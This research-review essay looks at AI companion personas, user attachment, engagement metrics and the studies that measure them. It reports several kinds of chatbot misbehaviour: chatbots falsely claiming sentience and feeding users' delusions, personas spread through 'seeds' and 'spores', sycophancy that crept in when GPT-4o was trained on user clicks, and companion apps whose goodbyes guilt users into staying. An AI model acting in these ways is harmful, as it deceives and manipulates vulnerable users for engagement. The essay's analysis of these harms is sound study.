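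A typical user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the model had written. Many then shared "seeds", short prompts that are supposed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Users also made "spores", fuller records of one persona that let it continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some campaigned for AI rights.

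These users seem to want continuity for the persona, recognition that it is a being of some kind, and contact with others like it. But they may not have arrived at these wishes alone. Lopez found that people with very different backgrounds posted about the same themes, and that some were upset to see others publish what they had thought were their own insights, which suggests they had not all copied the ideas from one another. There were almost no cases before January 2025, and the number rose sharply at the start of April, days after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. It fell after OpenAI withdrew the model in August.

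This is suggestive, but Lopez sought out such cases and had no comparison group or formal count. Seeds were circulating online, so some of the similarity could come from copying. The users were also unrepresentative. Lopez thought heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were the strongest predictors, and that romantic roleplay did not seem to matter.

Lopez compares the harmful cases to parasitism because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs and the user helps it to spread. Other cases seemed harmless or even helpful. One commenter objected that the users' beliefs explain their behaviour without the analogy. Anyone who thought a sentient being was in trouble might post strange texts on its behalf out of misguided altruism. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity were important motives, but argued that the model had also inflated the users'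 sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, presents earlier uses of the analogy as mostly descriptive and discusses what it would predict.

The commenter's explanation creates a problem for a developer who wants to give these users what they ask for. They may want a persona preserved because the model's output convinced them it is conscious. If that belief is false, preserving the persona would satisfy their request but help no one.

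Chat logs show that models can encourage this belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. One participant asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. The chatbot told the participant that they had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

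Conversations also tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. Such messages might keep people talking, or people already deeply involved might receive more of them, and Moore and colleagues could not tell which. They kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the 21.2% doesn't measure how often chatbots claim to be sentient with other users.

### Did users know what they had lost?

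People who missed GPT-4o often described its successors as cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether the newer models were less empathetic. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, ten messages each, about situations such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The researchers sent each script five times to GPT-4o, to o4-mini (an OpenAI reasoning model) and to GPT-5-mini (the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation). A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures drawn from clinical psychology.

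| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models' empathy scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but their scores on the other two measures did. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising that someone was in danger, but more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should come from a professional. The most serious safety result came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

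Keeman and Keeman think that users missed GPT-4o because its replies were more variable. It occasionally produced a remarkable one, and people remember peaks better than averages. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users didn't grow as attached to it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. If so, familiarity with GPT-4o could explain the attachment without variability. They also suggest that GPT-4o's tendency to send people to a doctor instead of advising them may have felt like care.

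The study does not show that the protesters were wrong. Every model had instructions to "be warm", which may have removed the difference people were complaining about. Most empathy scores were close to 9, which left little room for one model to stand out. The conversations also had no shared history or established character, and they used GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's developer interface instead of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. No human experts checked the scores, and the first author founded the company that runs the scoring tool.

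Keeman and Keeman measured empathy by whether a reply recognised, validated and reflected the user's feelings. A reply can do all of this and still sound like it came from a stranger to someone who has spent a year talking to "Rui".

There is also evidence that users noticed a real change. Wu records that OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, and later acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Users who complained that ChatGPT changed in the middle of an emotional conversation may well have been describing the switch to another model. So users can detect a change and still be mistaken about its cause. Some of GPT-4o's faults are also hard for users to notice. A person in crisis may not realise that the model has missed the signs of crisis, and may remember the conversation as comforting.

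### How far to trust what users say

People who post under a protest hashtag are trying to change a decision. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 38.6% were addressed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another 10% to OpenAI's own account. The posters had good reason to choose the most moving or principled argument, even if another mattered more to them. Wu therefore treats the reasons in the posts as public justifications and makes no claim about private motives.

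People who switched to GPT-5 without regret had nothing to protest, so these percentages don't measure how many ChatGPT users feel a certain way. But the posts do give detail about what some users want. People say they want a companion to stay the same, a warm tone, a say in which model they talk to, and someone who won't judge them. Retention figures don't distinguish between these wishes, though each calls for a different response. Developers could help with continuity by giving longer notice before retiring a model and letting people take a persona's history with them. They could also make a new model warmer or keep older ones available.

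Freedom from judgement is harder to provide safely. The member with borderline personality disorder found it restful to talk without watching for insults, but a model that never judges may also fail to correct a user who is wrong about a partner or about whether the model is alive.

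## When does use show what people want?

Protest posts and forum threads come from a small minority of users. Ratings, A/B tests and return visits cover far more people, but they are useful only as far as the revealed-preference assumption holds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption to economics, where it is meant to let an observer infer from people's choices what they prefer, and even how strongly.

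The assumption leaves room for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a version common in machine learning, in which the probability that someone chooses an option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)). Here U(c) is the value they can expect from the option, and β measures how reliably they pick the better one. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

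P(A) = σ(β × (U(A) − U(B))),

where σ is the same squeezing function that Meta used to train the reward model for its AI characters. So a reward model of this kind allows for people who sometimes slip, but not for errors that all lean the same way. If people tend to prefer flattery in the moment and regret it later, the training will treat flattery as something they value.

### What the assumption needs

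Behaviour is a good guide to what people want if they know what they are choosing, have real alternatives, can stop when they mean to, and did not get the desire from the product itself. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes revealed preferences, which are what people pick from the options they happen to notice, from considered preferences, which are what they would pick if they were well informed, had more to choose from and had enough self-control. The paper gives the example of people who complain about outrage on social media and still engage with it. They may underestimate how much it harms them over time, have nowhere better to go, or give in to an impulse.

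If someone talks to a ChatGPT persona most evenings, that use may not show what they want. They may not know that the model misses some signs of a crisis. If nobody else is awake at midnight, their choice shows that they prefer ChatGPT to talking to no one, but not that they prefer it to a friend. They may also talk for longer than they intended.

Months of talking to this persona may have created the wish to talk to it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction helps form people's preferences as well as revealing them, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want. Considered preference doesn't solve this problem, because a well-informed person with good alternatives and plenty of self-control might still want something only because a product taught them to.

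A developer can't dismiss every preference that a product has influenced, because most tastes come from experience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people sometimes change their own tastes on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better. They add that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

Considered preferences are also hard to observe. A developer can count how often someone returns, but has to infer what that person would choose under better conditions, and might infer whatever suits the company.

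### How a long session can hide a bad one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips to explain the problem of self-control. A party guest eats nearly all of them without thinking. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

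They then built a mathematical model of people using an online feed. The platform in the model wants only to benefit its users, but it can see only what they do. Each user has a reflective self, which looks ahead, and an impulsive self, which reacts to the last item. The model works like this:

- While the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v to the user on average.
- After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self will still gain from the next one. Otherwise it has had enough, and any further items are worth nothing.
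- After each item, there is also a probability p that the impulsive self will go straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave.
- The user could spend the same time on something else, worth W per item, so every item costs W.

A session therefore starts with items the user wants and may continue with items they don't. Let N be the expected number of wanted items. The user consumes one, and with probability q the situation repeats, so N = 1 + qN, which gives N = 1/(1−q). Let M be the expected number of unwanted items. With probability p the user consumes one and may then continue in the same way, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1−p).

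Each wanted item brings a net benefit of v − W on average, and each unwanted one a loss of W. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p).

Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same two expressions and use them in their main theorem. They add that a foresighted user won't visit if the expected benefit is negative, so both quantities are then zero.

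Suppose an item is worth 1.5 and outside time is worth 1:

| q (reflective self still gains) | p (impulsive self continues) | Expected items | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 16/19 (about 0.842) | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 if the user came | −1.50 |

Two of these sessions each last 7.3 items on average, but one gives the user 13 times as much benefit as the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart.

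A/B testing can make things worse for users. Suppose q stays at 0.8 and the platform keeps choosing whichever version holds people longest. As p rises from 0 to about 0.71, sessions grow from 5 items to 7.5, so every test looks like a success, but the user's benefit falls from 2.5 to zero. If p rises any further, a foresighted user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can change only p, maximising session length always leaves the user with no benefit.

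They call p "moreishness" and prove that it is one of only two ways in which engagement can mislead. If the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises benefit, it must either be more moreish or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second when one short video would have been enough. Even with no impulsive self, items worth 1.1 with q = 0.9 produce sessions of 10 items and a benefit of 1, while items worth 1.5 with q = 0.8 produce sessions of 5 items and a benefit of 2.5. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over several replies would have the same effect.

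A pull isn't always bad for the user, though. The same quality that makes content hard to leave can also make it more enjoyable, as a warm tone might in a chatbot. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting an item's value, v, rise with p. If v = 1.5 + p and q = 0.8, the benefit to the user is greatest when p is about 0.55, where it is 4.0, compared with 2.5 when there is no pull. Engagement, however, keeps rising until p is about 0.87. At that point the average session is 11.9 items, up from 6.2 when the benefit was greatest, and the benefit has fallen to zero. So a developer who finds that people have trouble leaving a persona still doesn't know whether it is bad for them.

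### From feeds to conversation

The basic problem carries over from feeds to chatbots, where a message count has the same flaw as session length.

The model also suggests that OpenAI has some reason to look at whether people return instead of how long they stay. The reflective self decides whether to visit, so a return visit shows that the user expects some benefit. It doesn't show how much, since in the example someone who gains 0.17 from each visit comes back just as someone who gains 2.17 does. The inference also fails if the user misjudges the downsides of a visit, or if the impulsive self opens the app.

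In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) applies a similar model to chatbots and asks whether users can correct the system themselves. A user's reflective self decides whether to engage, and their impulsive self decides for how long. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming them, even if this delays their progress.

Suppose affirming conversations last 40 messages on average and more challenging ones last 20. A system that maximises length will keep offering affirmation unless the user refuses it more than half the time, which would bring its average below 20 messages. Each refusal also gives up a conversation that had some value. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead can steer the system this way, and that the system steers the rest towards its own objective. Steering becomes much easier if users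 can signal disapproval in a way that takes a little effort, such as an extra click.

Other parts of the feed model fit conversation less well. A video feed can play the next item automatically, but a chatbot user usually has to write a message to continue. In one version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users must choose each item from a menu, and this forced choice interrupts the impulsive self. This suggests that chat could be less moreish than a feed. But the menu can also tempt people, because its previews appeal to the impulsive self before the reflective self decides. A chatbot can do something similar by ending its reply with an offer. In one of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot asked whether it and the user should "explore this idea more deeply".

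The model also treats items as independent, but replies in a conversation depend on one another. In those logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within its next three messages. Because a user and a chatbot can respond to each other's affection, p and q may change during a conversation.

Users also change between sessions, though the model assumes they don't. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used AI companions more at the start also used them more later, and that this sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing.

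The formula is also misleading when the value of time away from the chatbot changes. Suppose someone with q = 0.8 and p = 0.7 neglects their friends until an hour away from the chatbot is worth half what it was. W falls from 1 to 0.5, and the net benefit of a session rises from 0.17 to 3.83, only because the user has less to go back to. A developer who measured benefit this way could conclude that the product had become more valuable when it had actually helped make the user lonely.

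The only harm in the model is lost time. A feed item can waste a few minutes, but a conversation can also leave someone with a false belief about their partner, or about whether the chatbot is conscious. The benefit may also come later, as when someone finds it unpleasant to rehearse a difficult talk with ChatGPT but is glad of it the next day. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that training on which of two replies people prefer within a single session misses these effects, because it rewards replies that feel supportive at the time.

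One clear advantage of conversation over a feed is that users can say what they want in words. Lazar and colleagues propose recommender systems that use goals stated by users in ordinary language instead of inferring them from clicks. A chatbot user can also ask for honest criticism, or for a reminder to stop chatting at eleven. Developers can learn more about what users want on reflection from such requests than from a message count, though a user may still ignore the reminder.

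### The case for trusting behaviour

People usually know more about their own lives than a developer does. The forum member with borderline personality disorder who found an AI companion restful could compare it with years of exhausting conversations. A developer reading the logs would see only someone who talked to a chatbot a lot. Outsiders have also misread these uses, for instance by assuming that people who wrote romantic fiction with Character.AI were looking for company.

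Developers' interests and prejudices can also bias their judgment of whether use shows what people want. Companies that earn money from engagement have a reason to call every habit a need. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity gives a company a reason to call a harmless habit dangerous. Staff who find AI romance embarrassing may be too quick to conclude that users are trapped. Relying on evidence of how users behave limits how much these biases affect the conclusion.

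Overriding a competent adult's choice for their own good is paternalism, and many people object to it even when the choice is unwise. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes how this could happen through a model's training. If a chatbot won't write an email the way a user wants because it was trained not to, the people who decided how to train it have imposed their values on the user. The paper argues that this can in principle be coercive, even though those people never deal with the user directly. A user who can easily switch to another chatbot has less to complain about, but someone who has spent a year developing a persona with one chatbot may not be able to move it to another.

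Kleinberg and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to trust behaviour in some cases. They prove that if nothing on a platform is very moreish and all the items are about equally valuable, then maximising engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as possible. Those conditions could hold for a coding assistant. Whether they hold for an AI companion is an empirical question that depends partly on whether people's desire for more of an experience matches how much they like it.

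Their model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones and gives no value to anything the user does after that self would want to stop. Those who see behaviour as evidence of what people want could reject this assumption, because reflective judgements can be mistaken. Someone who has absorbed other people's contempt for AI companions might resolve to give theirs up, keep talking to it anyway, and be better off for it.

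These arguments are strongest against bans and refusals. They are weaker when users ask for help with self-control, for example by turning on break reminders, because the developer is then carrying out the user's own decision. Kleinberg and colleagues don't think a good host would remove all the chips, and they distinguish products like chips from cigarettes, for which a ban might be best. The charge of paternalism also doesn't apply when the use mainly harms someone other than the user.

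It is also hard for developers to leave people's choices alone, because any personality they give a chatbot will encourage some habits and discourage others. If an update made the model more flattering and people then talked to it more, the developer would already have influenced the choice it was being told to respect. Reversing the update would interfere with users no more than releasing it did, although people who had grown attached to the new version would still lose something.

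### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using behaviour as evidence of people's preferences. They also argue that AI should not be built around those preferences, even if developers knew them accurately. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on their critique, examined 94 research papers and found that most relied heavily on preferences instead of defining values.

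They argue in part that a preference reveals very little, because it ranks one option above another without the reason for the ranking. A preference can also be a tendency to choose an option, a greater liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. Two people may both prefer a patient persona to a blunt one, the first because it helps them practise talking to strangers and the second because it lets them avoid strangers. Their choices would look the same on record, so a developer would need to know the values behind them to tell what either person would want from the next version.

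Preferences can also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. The person may be unable to rank these options or call them equal. Someone deciding between a companion who is always there and friends who sometimes let them down could be in a similar position. If they pick the companion tonight, a reward model will record a ranking they may not have.

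The argument most relevant to companionship is about how preferences change. One way to keep using preferences as a guide is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this partly works, because it covers people who are mistaken or still learning about themselves. But they argue that it fails when someone's values really change, or when their preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so information can't settle which should count. If the system serves whatever the person currently wants, it can succeed by changing what they want.

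They propose that developers instead align an AI system with norms suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what the user values. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It can put the user's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, but it lets those values change and does not manipulate them. It also considers other people's interests.

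Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something close to this. The annotators who rate replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. Meta's annotators, however, ranked replies by how engaging they were, which is also a standard, but a questionable one for a good assistant.

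Somebody has to write the norms. If the developer does, the problem of paternalism returns, because a user who wants a devoted partner gets a company's idea of a good assistant instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the norms, and that agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Where actual agreement isn't possible, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept. That gives developers a lot of freedom to decide what absent users would have agreed to.

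They also say disagreement matters less when a system has little effect on anyone but the user, because each person can then have an AI that serves their own goals. A private conversation with a persona often fits that description. So their view may leave much about these conversations up to the user, within limits that prevent manipulation and harm to others.

A defender of preferences can add that nobody can read values directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and conclude that preferences can serve as informative proxies for values but should not be the target. A developer who agreed would still run surveys and study usage. If a persona became popular, the developer would find out what people get from it before deciding whether to make it more popular.

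Repurposing creates a further difficulty for the proposal because the system's role is in dispute. The ideal of a good assistant suits someone who wants help with a letter. But a person who has spent a year talking to ChatGPT as a partner has given it another role, and a good partner or a convincing fictional character would behave differently from a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the norms should fit each system's scope and uses, but don't say whether a developer's intentions or a user's habits determine those uses.

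## Does the product create the demand, and do users benefit?

Someone who talks to a persona every evening may enjoy it, or may feel an urge to return that has little to do with enjoyment. Psychologists call the pleasure an experience gives "liking" and the urge to seek or continue it "wanting". The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it, as when a gambler keeps playing after it stops being fun. If a chatbot makes people want it more without making them like it more or feel better, their return visits are weak evidence of a need. Researchers can test this by changing how the chatbot behaves and measuring the effect on demand.

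### A month with warm and cold models

Kirk and colleagues' survey found that a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. They also built five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how relationship-seeking they were. A relationship-seeking model encourages users to bond with it by joking, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience and disclosing more about "itself" as the conversations go on.

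The team made these versions with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues used almost 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, to find a list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. During a conversation, the activations h at one layer become

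h + λv,

where λ is the dose. The warmest version had λ = 1 and the coldest λ = −1, with steps at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. At zero the model behaved as usual. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can often undo them by asking the model to change its tone. When the team simulated such requests, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, and steered models by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and that its replies stayed coherent.

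The main trials involved 3,534 UK adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions a month later. Each trial randomized which version people got, whether they discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

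The table compares people who used the warm models (λ above zero) for a month with those who used the cold ones (λ below zero). The two health measures are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another. All other scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
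| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Seeing it as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

The warm models lost most of their lead in appeal. About half of the change came from people liking the cold models more, and ratings of the warm ones fell by only about 3 points over the month. But a sign of wanting, sadness at the end of the week's conversations, rose in every group, and faster with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress.

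That rise isn't necessarily worrying because, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. But participants felt less understood each week, and this decline was also faster with the warm models. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to that.

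The team also looked for attachment in participants' behaviour. At the end, participants could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the model, for no extra pay. After a month, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were twice as high as after a single conversation. The share who stayed did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so some may have stayed out of politeness.

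### Did the warm models create a demand or reveal one?

People were randomly assigned to a warm model, so the model's manner must have caused the 5.8-point difference in intentions to seek AI companionship. A single conversation had no such effect a month later, so repeated contact seems to matter. This is good evidence that a developer's choices can change how much companionship people ask for.

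People can also try something and discover that they had wanted it all along. Someone who had never considered an AI companion might enjoy a month with one and reasonably plan to continue. In that case, we would expect them to keep liking it or to be better off. Kirk and colleagues found little sign of either in the averages. Right after a conversation, warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the boost shrank over the month and did not show up in the questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing.

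Individual results were more mixed. The team sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell:

- Both rose for 45.2%.
- Both fell for 18.1%.
- Liking rose while wanting fell for 13.8%.
- Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0%, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency may be forming.

About one more person showed the last pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm model instead of political conversations with a cold one. However, the sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. The 23.0% is not a rate of addiction, and in the largest group, liking and wanting the model increased together, as one would expect if it met a need.

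Appeal, attachment and future demand all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, about λ = 0.5. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because its displays of emotion seemed excessive for a machine. A developer who adjusted warmth to get the best ratings would therefore end up near the setting that also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28.

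The trials have important limits as evidence about repurposing. The researchers paid people to hold short daily conversations on topics from a menu, and most of them had not used AI for company in the previous year. Someone who has chosen a companion, named it and talked to it for hours might become much more attached, but might also gain more from it. The trials also used a model far less capable than the leading ones.

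The health results mainly compare warm models with cold ones, so they don't show that talking to AI has no effect. People who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, by 0.09 standard deviations, while people who discussed their feelings showed no such gain. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to the trials. Within the four-week trial, which did randomly assign topics, emotional conversations led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

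### How short-term approval entered ChatGPT's training

Developers usually collect ratings soon after a reply, when a warm model has its biggest advantage. Warmth can also bring flattery. On a test of sycophancy, the average score of Kirk and colleagues' model rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a wider range of λ than participants in the main trials encountered. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update as sycophantic, which shows that a company can encourage flattery unintentionally when it trains a model to win approval.

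OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering users, ChatGPT began to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI attributed the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new ways of using feedback and memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

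A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each reply by a weighted average of the main signal and users' clicks:

| Reply | Main signal | Users' clicks | Total if clicks count for 10% | Total if clicks count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest reply with the smaller weight and flattery with the larger one, although neither the replies nor people's opinions of them have changed. OpenAI's account did not include the actual weights.

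In its first explanation, reposted on its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The A/B tests it ran before release counted clicks, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so they measured much the same kind of approval that the new training signal rewarded. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate its research on emotional reliance.

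The episode shows how a product can attract people in ways nobody planned, but OpenAI published no measurements of how much extra demand the update created. User feedback can still be useful, since it was one of the things OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it recognised the problem. People's clicks after single replies seem to have been a different kind of evidence from their reports after a few days with the model.

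### Keeping people from leaving

Some companion apps send replies that discourage users from ending a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps to see how common this is. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

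In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of answers used emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31.0%. Some answers suggested the user was leaving too soon or hurting the companion, and others hinted at something the user would miss. A few described the companion physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative answers, so an app can offer companionship without them.

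The researchers then tested whether the tactics work on people. Their sample was 1,161 American adults, excluding those who failed a simple check. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye message. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to reply either politely or with one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

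After the polite answer, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative messages also kept people longer, but by less. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages in all five conditions. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use in any of them.

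The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In 75.4% of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% they answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. An engagement measure would have counted the manipulative messages as successes. Like the unwanted items in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of online feeds, they lengthen a session after the user has had enough.

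The tactics also had a downside for the companies. In a final experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect.

The audit shows what the apps did, but not why. On some apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character's pleas to stay might have come from the story its creator had in mind. Someone who enjoys dramatic roleplay might want that. De Freitas and colleagues argue that this behaviour is the default, since it appeared after only four exchanges. They did not test general-purpose assistants, so their figures don't measure how often ChatGPT or Claude does this. The audit does show that a chatbot can get people who are trying to leave to use it more.

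### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Users may still benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reported that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long experiment with 314 people, talking to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day reduced loneliness. This seems to be mainly because people felt heard, which helps explain why some forum users valued having somewhere safe to express their feelings.

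A later trial found no lasting benefit from chatting with an AI. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported that loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a person.

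These results are compatible if a conversation with a chatbot gives relief that soon wears off. Kirk and colleagues similarly found better moods after each chat but no improvement over the month. Texting another student may also have been unusually helpful in the trial, because two new students at the same university have a lot in common and can become friends. The trial suggests that a university should introduce its students to one another before it offers them a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about people who are awake at midnight and have nobody to text.

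A third experiment complicates the idea that AI companions are especially habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. People normally return to an activity they have practised daily, so a habit alone doesn't show that a product exploits a psychological weakness. Researchers need a comparison like this one to attribute the habit to companionship.

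### What OpenAI and MIT found among ChatGPT users

The experiments on loneliness used chatbots set up as companions. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT itself. According to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI had never before studied its users' emotional attachment to the product.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

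Power users showed more emotional cues, and for some cues more than twice as many. Most of them still rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number showed the cues in over half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional cues generally stayed level or became less common, though they increased for a minority. If heavy use of ChatGPT drew everyone into a closer bond, we would expect a more general increase. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the increases.

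In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

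By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't separate its effects from those of holidays or the season. The averages also exclude people who dropped out, whose experience may have differed.

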